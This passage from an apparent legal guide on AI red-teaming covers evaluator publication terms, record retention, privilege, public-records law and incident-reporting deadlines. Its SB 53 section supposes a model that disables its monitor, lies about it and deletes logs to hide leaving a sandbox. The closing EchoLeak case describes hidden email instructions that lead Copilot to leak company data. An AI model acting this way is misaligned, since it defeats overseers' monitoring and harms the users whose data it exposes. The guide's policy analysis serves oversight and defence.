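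These are good reasons to protect particular facts, since a safety report that helped competitors build stronger models faster would partly defeat its purpose. They are weaker reasons to let the developer alone decide which facts to protect, because a paragraph that contains a trade secret may also contain a damaging finding.

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mostly to its narrow access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors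 can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The critics are right that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately. Evaluators can request only the records they know about, and an employee worried about an ignored alert is unlikely to discuss it in front of a company representative. Access to Slack is harder to settle because the messages also contain personal matters and customers' secrets. The contract could let evaluators search agreed channels and dates, and have someone outside the tested team remove unrelated material.

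### The White House Accord and the EU Code

Anthropic and OpenAI had another reason to hire evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

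The reported deadline is for hiring an auditor, so a company could apparently meet it by signing a contract before anyone has examined a model. Auditors hired in December will start before the standards exist, so their contracts should allow the scope to change in February. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping its Accord commitments. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's broader promise. The Accord does not apply to the bank. A company that misses the deadline breaks a public promise but does not violate a statute, although falsely claiming to have kept the promise could lead to a consumer protection case.

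The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a way to comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to testing the models themselves. They can go without independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. Evaluators need expertise, good information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, time and resources.

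The Code also asks signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. Under the disclosure procedure for this research, the developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. That limit doesn't automatically apply to a contracted test before release, but it is a reasonable starting point for negotiating the contract's own limit.

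### A publication clause without a veto

A developer and an evaluator could agree to the following terms:

1. The evaluator decides what its report concludes and may publish it without the developer's approval. This includes findings about unreleased models.
2. The evaluator sends the developer a full draft 20 working days before publication. The developer has ten working days to point out errors and request cuts. If it does not reply in time, the evaluator may publish.
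3. The developer may request a cut only where a passage contains personal data, privileged legal advice, customers' secrets, technical details that would help a competitor build a model, or working instructions for an attack that nobody has fixed. It must give the category and the reason. It may not request a cut because a finding is unfavourable.
4. The evaluator may replace the passage with a general description that does not reveal the secret.
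5. If the two sides disagree, a reviewer whom both chose before the test decides within five working days. The disputed passage stays out until then.
6. The developer may hold back details of an unfixed attack for up to 30 working days after it receives the draft. The reviewer may extend this once if publication would put people in serious danger. The rest of the report can appear on time.
7. The report states what access the developer refused, how many passages it cut and in which categories, and whether the cuts affected the evidence or the conclusions.
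8. These rights continue if either side ends the contract. Nothing in the contract prevents a report that the law requires or protects.

Developers are most likely to resist the fifth point, because a reviewer's mistake could permanently expose a secret. They can reduce that risk by choosing a reviewer with technical knowledge and keeping the right to ask a court for an urgent order. A small university may not be able to afford a reviewer; a committee of the developer's independent directors would be cheaper but less neutral. The first point conflicts with OpenAI's rule on internal-only models. If the developer is mainly worried about revealing a future product, the report can call it "an unreleased model".

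The bank would need to check the model developer's publication policy before using the same clause with its own evaluator. Even between a developer and an evaluator, the clause would not always make the evidence public. Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report might count as technical details that help competitors, and a neutral reviewer could well have agreed to cut it.

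## What records must be kept, and who can demand them?

Evidence that a developer cuts from an evaluator's public report stays in someone's files. Years later, a court, a regulator, a journalist, or a customer who believes the test exposed her data may be able to demand it. Before a test, reviewers should decide which records it will create, how long to keep each one, and which ones legal privilege might protect.

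### What each record proves

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who allowed which methods, on which systems and dates | That the testers kept to it |
| Test plan | Why the institution ran the test and what precautions it chose | Much at all, if someone edited it afterwards |
| Model version | Which model, hidden instructions and filters the results describe | How a later version behaves |
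| Test log | What the testers and agents did, and in what order | What an agent did on systems that the log did not cover |
| Findings | What the institution knew, and from what date | How often the flaw occurs, unless failed attempts are included |
| Decisions on fixes | Who repaired or accepted each flaw, and why | That the repair worked, without a retest |
| Deletion certificate | That a named person reports having deleted stated files | That no other copy exists |

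An organization needs to keep its red-teaming findings together with its decisions on fixes. If a bank learns in March that its chatbot leaks account details and fixes the leak in April, records of both steps show that it took care. If only the record of the finding survives, the bank appears to have known of the danger and done nothing, which would help a customer who sued for negligence. Reviewers can require a written decision on every finding, even if the decision is to accept the risk.

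A log is also more convincing if nobody could have altered it unnoticed. Each evening, the testers can compute a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) and store it separately from the log. An agent under test should not be able to edit its own log.

### How long must an institution keep them?

No single retention period covers all red-teaming records in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The period depends on who runs the test and what the system does:

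| Rule | Who is bound | What they must keep | Period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, automatic logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Logs the system generates in use | At least 6 months | Applies from the same dates |
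| EU Code of Practice | Developers of systemic-risk models that signed it | Evaluation methods and results | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | Voluntary, in effect |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Information they cut from required publications | 5 years | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Information they cut from required publications | 5 years | In force from 1 January 2027 |
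| HIPAA | US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Required security documentation, such as risk assessments | 6 years | In force |
| EU medical device law | Manufacturers | Technical documentation | 10 years after the last device goes on the market, 15 for implants | In force |
| US Federal Records Act | Federal agencies | Agency records | Set by schedules that the National Archives approves | In force |

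The technical documentation covered by Article 18 of the EU AI Act must include test logs and signed test reports, under Annex IV. Article 18 does not mention red-teaming, but a company that red-teams its own hiring software before launch may have to keep the log for ten years. It should mask personal data in the copy it keeps. Financial institutions keep the documentation with the other records they hold under financial services law.

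The six-month rule applies to a different kind of log, the one a high-risk system generates automatically while it runs. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* lists the rule under Article 12, which requires the logging, but Articles 19 and 26 set the minimum period.

The Code of Practice adds record-keeping and reporting requirements for the largest models. According to the EU AI Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. Their reports to the AI Office must include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A developer that deleted its raw outputs as soon as it finished the report could not supply additional samples. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories also keep superseded versions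 of their general model documentation for ten years.

Under the final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, published by the New York State Senate, a developer that redacts a required publication must explain the redaction and keep the redacted information for five years. California's rule, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is almost identical. The governor signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Early summaries, such as Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), describe the version it replaced, which would have required developers to keep safety protocols for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years, and to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the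 tests.

The replacement is much less useful for red-teaming because it does not require developers to keep a test log. Developers still have good reason to keep one, because both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that had deleted its log would struggle to show that it was reasonable to say "our tests found no serious danger". In New York, the penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

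No AI-specific rule sets a record-retention period for the bank's customer-service chatbot, which is probably not high-risk and runs on someone else's model. The bank has to choose its own retention periods and be able to justify them.

### When one law requires deletion and another forbids it

The GDPR requires an organisation to delete personal data it no longer needs, but a legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that could be evidence in a lawsuit.

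In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins when an organisation reasonably expects litigation, which can be months before anyone sues. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. Routine deletion before the duty begins is normally acceptable, so an institution is much safer with a deletion schedule it has followed for years than with one it adopted a week after a complaint.

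English courts require lawyers to tell their clients to preserve relevant documents, including files due for automatic deletion, as soon as litigation is contemplated.

Under the GDPR, people cannot insist on erasure where an organisation needs their data for a legal claim, or where EU or member state law obliges it to keep the data. An American court order does not meet the second condition, so a European institution that receives one usually has to rely on the exception for legal claims, and can keep only the data the claim requires.

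### The *New York Times* preservation order

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and other news organisations followed. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of them. On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

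OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, and he refused in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The inference is plausible, but the order kept the deleted chats of millions of people because a few might have deleted theirs for that reason.

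The order also affected red-teamers. OpenAI said at the time that it covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers who used its API without an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. A tester who had promised an ethics board that OpenAI would delete the prompts after 30 days could no longer keep that promise, even if the tester had no connection to the lawsuit. A test plan should therefore describe the developer's normal deletion period as a policy that a court can suspend.

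The two sides later agreed to end the order. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI resume deleting new logs from 26 September 2025, except those from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, apart from those of users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Its ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) continued.

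The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to hand over the logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and in December she declined to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search for and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Stein upheld Wang's rejection of that offer in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Wang had reasoned that conversations without the plaintiffs' articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she thought sufficient for users' privacy: a sample in place of tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying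 details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reciting protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). On 9 July the news organisations asked her to penalise the company, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data for their work (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They cite an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier statements (O'Brien and Noveck (2026), *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). By 15 July Wang had only asked for a timetable for written arguments (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion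 by New York Times* (2026)), so a reviewer should check the docket for a ruling. California's attorney general has similarly complained that OpenAI withheld details from his investigation.

If the accusation is correct, OpenAI's main mistake was misdescribing what it could search. An institution can avoid this by keeping a short inventory of where its test logs are, which tools can search them, and who knows how to use those tools.

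### A retention schedule for one log

Suppose the bank is in Dublin. Its testers finish on 12 February 2027, and a retest on 30 April confirms that the fixes work. The bank could adopt this schedule:

| Part of the record | Delete on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs that contain personal data | 30 May 2027 | Engineers need them until the retest, plus 30 days to resolve any doubts |
| The agent's actions and network traffic | 12 February 2028 | The owner of another system may take months to notice an intrusion |
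| Masked examples and scores | 31 March 2028 | The bank will compare them with next year's test |
| Authorisation, test plan and model version | 12 February 2034 | Seven years after the test |
| Findings, decisions on fixes and deletion certificates | Seven years after the bank retires this version of the chatbot | Customers could bring claims about any day on which it was running |

The seven years come from Irish limitation law. Most contract claims expire six years after the breach, and someone who files on the last day normally has up to another year to serve the papers on the bank. An institution elsewhere would need to use its local limitation period.

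On 10 May 2027, a customer's solicitor writes that the chatbot showed the customer's balance to a stranger in March. The bank should now expect a lawsuit, so it suspends the deletion due on 30 May and tells the outside evaluator and the model developer to do the same. Its lawyers then move the material about her account and about the same kind of leak to a store that few people can open, and release everything else for deletion. The bank suspends deletion before selecting what to keep because it might otherwise destroy something it turns out to need.

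The claim settles in January 2029, and a lawyer lifts the hold in writing. The normal deletion date has already passed, so the bank promptly deletes the material and collects deletion certificates from the evaluator and the developer. These should cover backups and subcontractors' copies. If the log had contained an illegal image of a child, the hold would not have made it lawful to keep the image, and the bank would have needed to involve the police immediately.

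### How legal privilege works

Lawyers often advise companies to run red-teaming through them so that opponents in a lawsuit cannot read the results. Whether that works in the United States depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Was the document a communication between a client and a lawyer? It can also qualify if it came from an expert whom the lawyer needed in order to advise, such as an engineer who explained the technology.
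2. Did both sides intend to keep it confidential, and did they?
3. Was its purpose to get or give legal advice? Where a document also had a business purpose, most courts ask which one was primary.
4. Has the client given up the protection by sharing the document?

A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. This protection is weaker because an opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the material.

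Privilege protects communications, but the underlying facts are still open to discovery. For example, "The chatbot revealed a balance in 6 of 300 attempts" is a fact, while "This probably breaches our duty to keep data secure, so we advise delaying the launch" is legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that an opponent can question employees under oath about what the system does, even if those employees learned it only from a privileged report.

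One paper, written when no court had ruled directly on legal privilege for AI red-teaming, predicts that privilege would apply if a lawyer directed the test in order to advise on specific laws. It recommends as a precedent a 2015 ruling about a data breach at the US retailer Target. Target ran one investigation for the business and another for its lawyers, and the court protected most of the lawyers' investigation. Following that model, a company would hire one team to improve its chatbot and a second, through outside lawyers, to look for legal liability. The second team's contract would state its legal purpose, and only employees who needed the findings would see them.

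### Capital One and *Heppner*

The Capital One case shows how this advice can fail. In 2019 the American bank disclosed that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million people. It already had an incident-response contract with Mandiant, a security firm. The bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but under their direction, and Mandiant sent the lawyers its report. Customers who were suing the bank asked for the report.

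In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach, and a district judge agreed in June. Both concluded that Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even if nobody had sued. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense, not a legal one. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In January 2021, a court in Washington rejected a law firm's claim that it had run two separate investigations after being hacked, because the supposed business investigation had produced no report of its own.

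Most red-teaming would do badly on the same question. A developer that must test under Article 55 of the AI Act, or a bank that tests every product before launch, would have produced the results anyway, whether or not a lawyer's name was on the contract. The advice is more convincing for a narrow test that the company would not otherwise run, such as one to check whether a claimant's allegation of discrimination is true.

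In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that documents a defendant had created with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not privileged. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to work out his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents from his home. Rakoff found that they were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it might disclose their chats to others, and Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also rejected work product protection, because the lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

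The judge left open the possibility that Claude could arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent, like an expert they had hired, if they had told Heppner to use it. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) is right that the judge applied ordinary principles and did not hold that using AI always destroys privilege. The judge also wrote that Heppner had given up any privilege in his lawyers' information by typing it into Claude. A red-teamer could easily make the same mistake by pasting a lawyer's memo into a public chatbot and asking for a summary or for new attacks based on it. A business account whose terms promise confidentiality would be safer, although *Heppner* did not decide that question.

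The ruling does not bind other courts, and Rakoff acknowledged that he disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the ruling with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work a litigant had prepared with AI. Rakoff's narrower view of work product may matter less in civil cases, because the federal rule for them expressly covers material a party prepares for itself.

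### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Legal advice privilege, one of two kinds of privilege in English law, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, including an in-house lawyer who is giving legal advice. But in a 2003 case involving the Bank of England, the Court of Appeal held that only the employees responsible for seeking legal advice count as the client. This privilege would therefore not normally cover a report by the bank's testers or an outside evaluator, even if a lawyer had asked for it.

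Litigation privilege covers reports from third parties only if the institution reasonably expects litigation and the report's dominant purpose is to prepare for it. A routine test before launch meets neither condition. The American method of hiring testers through a law firm is therefore of little use in London unless a dispute is already likely.

In European Commission competition investigations, the Court of Justice protects a company's communications with lawyers only if the lawyers are independent and qualified in the European Economic Area (EEA), and the communications relate to the company's defence. In its 2010 *Akzo Nobel* judgment, the Court refused to protect emails with an in-house lawyer because an employee is less independent of the company than an outside lawyer. Advice from a firm's New York office is also unprotected, as is advice from London lawyers without an EEA qualification.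 The Commission will probably take the same approach under the AI Act, because the Court's reasoning did not depend on the subject of the investigation.

National courts in the EU apply their own privilege rules, which vary. Irish courts generally treat in-house legal advice the same as advice from outside lawyers. The Dublin bank's memo from its own lawyer could therefore be privileged in a customer's lawsuit but open to the Commission.

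### Does privilege make testing safer?

Eichen and colleagues argue that thorough red-teaming produces many records, and that companies have a reason not to create them if an opponent could use them to show that the company knew about a flaw. A tester who expects a hostile lawyer to read every note may write less or avoid the most worrying questions. Legal privilege could also encourage a company to ask its lawyers whether a flaw is illegal while there is still time to fix it.

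The same privilege can hide a danger from the people it threatens. A company could find that its chatbot gives harmful medical advice, keep selling it, and withhold the report from an injured customer. The customer could still question the company's employees, but would have to know what to ask. Privilege also conflicts with outside oversight. Eichen and colleagues consider it safest to disclose little or nothing from a privileged test to regulators or the public, because a partial disclosure can expose related documents. A developer bound by Article 55 cannot follow that advice for the testing the article requires, because it must document the tests and the AI Office can demand the documents.

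Some evidence suggests that the precautions themselves do damage. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people involved in responding to cyberattacks. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements or write a final report, and restricted who inside the company could learn the conclusions. The interviews were about breaches, which are much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than routine tests are, but the precautions recommended for red-teaming are similar. Restricting who may read a finding could keep it from the engineer who could fix the problem.

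A company has a strong case for protecting its lawyers' advice but a weak one for protecting its test results, because a responsible company needs the results whether or not anyone sues. The bank can have its testers write an ordinary report for the engineers, covering only what they did and what happened, and assume that a court will one day read it. Its lawyers can then put their advice in a separate memo. The report should not include guesses about liability, and the memo should not contain the only copy of any test result.

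A company may also want to use its testing in its own defence. DLA Piper noted in 2025 that the Colorado AI Act offered a defence to companies that found a violation through red-teaming and then corrected it. A company that relied on such a defence would have to show the court its tests and could not withhold the unfavourable parts. A reviewer should check the Act's current text before counting on this defence.

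### Freedom of information

The public normally can't demand a private bank's test log, although a customer can use the GDPR to request any of their own data it contains. Anyone can, however, request records from US federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and similar state laws usually cover state universities. A professor at a public university who red-teams a chatbot may therefore have to release emails and logs unless the state exempts research.

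Records that a company sends to a government agency can also become public. Federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. Under the RAISE Act, New York's public records law does not cover reports of critical safety incidents or of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. California's SB 53 has a similar exemption. These exemptions protect security details, but they also prevent outsiders from checking what a developer told the state.

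In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, including the AI Security Institute's parent department, and most universities. They generally have 20 working days to reply to a request. The Act also covers information that a contractor holds on a public body's behalf, so a university cannot avoid a request by leaving the log with its evaluator. The Act has exemptions for national security, legal privilege and commercial interests, but the public body must usually weigh them against the public interest in disclosure, and a confidentiality clause cannot remove that duty. Once someone has requested a log, destroying it to prevent its release is a crime, even if the retention schedule would soon have allowed its deletion.

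EU citizens and residents can request documents that the Commission holds, including those a developer sent to the AI Office. The Commission has 15 working days to reply but can extend the deadline. It can withhold documents to protect commercial interests, legal advice or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. National law governs requests to national authorities.

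Before a private company shares anything with a public tester, the two should agree which parts are sensitive and put them in a separate annex, with a reason for each. The tester must still decide for itself when a request arrives, but it will not have to search thousands of prompts for trade secrets within 20 days.

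## Who must be told about findings and incidents, and how soon?

After some tests, an institution must report what happened without being asked, sometimes within a day. A public university can wait for a freedom of information request before it releases a test log. The law treats a bad answer, a weakness, a leak and an injury differently, although testers tend to call anything that goes wrong an "incident".

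### Four events with different duties

Suppose the bank's testers get its chatbot to recommend putting a whole pension into one cryptocurrency. The output is harmful, but only a tester read it and nobody lost money. No general law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires the bank to report it. The bank may still want to tell the model developer, and its contract may require it to.

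If the testers find a prompt that makes the chatbot open other customers' files, they have found a security vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Most reporting laws don't apply until somebody has exploited it. China's rules are the main exception.

Under the GDPR, a personal-data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. It is a breach if the chatbot has shown one real customer's balance to another, even once and by accident.

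The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses.

One finding can move through several of these categories. On Monday the testers discover the prompt that opens other people's files. On Wednesday the bank's engineers search the chatbot's records and find that a customer used the same trick in March, so the bank now has a personal-data breach as well. Somebody should therefore record each finding's event type and update it when new facts arrive.

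### When an authorised test is a reportable breach

If a tester opens a real customer's file with the bank's permission and within the plan, the access is authorised and is not itself a personal-data breach. It may still violate the GDPR in other ways, such as lacking a lawful basis.

Reporting duties change when the test goes outside the plan. Suppose the evaluator expected invented customers, but an engineer connected the chatbot to the live database by mistake and the evaluator read 40 real files. The bank has disclosed personal data to someone not authorised to see it. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance on breach notification, if the bank can trust the evaluator to delete the data, the risk may be low enough that it need not notify the regulator. The bank must still record the breach and its reasons for not notifying.

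The bank has 72 hours to tell the regulator, starting when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the evaluator notices the real files at 3 pm on Tuesday and tells the bank at 5 pm, the bank normally has until 5 pm on Friday. The evaluator, as the bank's processor, must tell the bank without undue delay, so its contract should set a deadline in hours.

American breach laws are often more lenient toward testers. Under California's law, it is not a breach if a company's employee or agent acquires personal information in good faith for the company's purposes, provided that nobody misuses the information or discloses it further. If this exclusion does not apply, the company must tell affected Californians within 30 days of discovering the breach, a deadline that took effect in January 2026.

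A test can also cause a reportable outage. DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, defines an incident as an event "unplanned" by the firm, so the bank has nothing to report if it deliberately takes a test server offline. But if its 50,000 automated prompts bring down the live payment service, the bank may have to report the outage within hours, because it planned only the test.

U.S. law is clearer for critical infrastructure. A 2022 statute tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to exempt from reporting any event that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. The 72-hour reporting duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, so reviewers should check whether it has. The exemption would not cover an agent that strayed into someone else's network, because that owner made no request.

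### The deadlines

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice (in force; the Code is voluntary) | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | The developer | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the Act, without undue delay. Under the Code, 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
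| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | The provider | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting a product's security | The product's manufacturer | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72. Final report 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the details for an incident |
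| NIS2 Directive (through national laws) | Significant incident | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | The national incident response team or authority | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month later |
| DORA (in force) | Major technology incident | Financial firms | The financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
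| GDPR, EU and UK versions (in force) | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The controller | The data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours where feasible. Affected people without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police |
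| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Developers of the most powerful models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| US securities rules (in force) | Material cybersecurity incident | Listed companies | The public, through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |
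| China's vulnerability rules (since September 2021) | Vulnerability in a network product | The product's provider | The industry ministry's platform | 2 days |

The deadlines start at different moments. A listed American company has four business days to file after it decides that an incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay, but a slow investigation can legitimately delay the filing by weeks. The GDPR allows less delay because its deadline runs from when the organization becomes aware of the breach. Testers should record the hour they first suspected a problem, since a regulator may later ask why the bank dated its awareness two days after a tester's message.

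The Cyber Resilience Act, the newest of the European duties, requires actively exploited vulnerabilities to be reported within 24 hours. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The preamble adds that flaws found through good-faith testing should not trigger mandatory notification. The bank therefore does not have to report a flaw under this rule just because its own testers found it. It may have to report if its records show that an attacker had already used the flaw and the chatbot is part of a product the bank supplies, such as its mobile app. A chatbot that exists only as a website usually falls outside the Act.

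In China, by contrast, a provider that learns of a vulnerability in its product, including through testing, must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if no one has exploited it. The rules also forbid people to publish the details before a fix is available, except after an assessment with the provider and a report to the authorities. People also may not send unpublished details to organisations abroad other than the product's provider. It is unclear whether a jailbreak that only produces offensive text is a "vulnerability" under these rules, but a prompt injection that exposes customers' files probably is.

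The UK has no reporting duty specific to AI. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services and some digital providers to report significant incidents within 72 hours. A bill introduced in November 2025 would also require a warning within 24 hours, and reviewers should check whether it is now law.

Two other deadlines may change. The European Commission has proposed giving organisations 96 hours to report a personal-data breach and requiring reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk. The half of the Digital Omnibus containing this proposal is unfinished, so the 72-hour rule still applies. In the United States, banking groups petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2025 to repeal its four-day rule.

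Almost all of these duties fall on whoever owns the affected system or makes the product. If the bank's agent breaks into a supplier's server, the supplier may have to notify its regulator within 24 hours, but no rule in the table plainly requires the bank to tell the supplier, which may not otherwise know about the intrusion.

### Deceptive models under SB 53

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This counts only when it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit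 this behavior".

Suppose a model switches off its own monitor, then lies about it when asked. If this happens in a test the developer built to give the model that chance, the developer does not have to report it within 15 days, however alarming the result. If it happens while the model is writing ordinary code for the company's engineers, the developer has to report it, provided that it meets the statute's test for catastrophic risk.

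In a harder case between those two, the model deletes part of a log during a test of hacking ability to hide that it left the sandbox. The test was not designed to elicit deception, so on the natural reading the exclusion does not apply. A developer could reply that the test included the monitor partly to see whether the model would evade it. The test plan should therefore state beforehand which behaviour the test is meant to elicit.

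The exclusion is sensible because developers need to provoke deception to study it. If the law required an emergency report every time they succeeded, it would discourage the most useful tests, and the state would receive thousands of reports about staged events.

The drawback is that the state may not hear promptly about a trend. If one model evades its monitor in 2 per cent of trials and its successor does so in 40 per cent, the change is important even though every trial was staged. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. These summaries might include the 40 per cent figure, but the statute does not require them to. Requiring developers to report totals from such tests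 every few months would alert the state to such trends without treating each trial as an emergency.

The injury requirement probably leaves out more incidents than the evaluation exclusion does. The many losses of control that California's attorney general attributes to OpenAI would be reportable as such only if someone died or was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but injured nobody.

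New York's legislature passed a broader version of the RAISE Act in 2025. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request and critical failures of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final text largely follows California's definition. The European Code is broader in one respect, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring an injury, and it mentions cyberattacks and a model that copies out its own weights.

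### Coordinated disclosure

Even when no law requires anyone to report a vulnerability, the people who can fix it still need to know about it. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those people, then publishing on an agreed timetable. In ordinary software, 90 days is a common deadline for publishing. The deadline keeps the company from ignoring the report, and the delay gives users time to install a fix before criminals learn about the flaw.

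This can work for AI products. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later obey them and leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers by May, and both companies disclosed it publicly in June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. The process went smoothly partly because Microsoft controlled the product, the servers and the fix.

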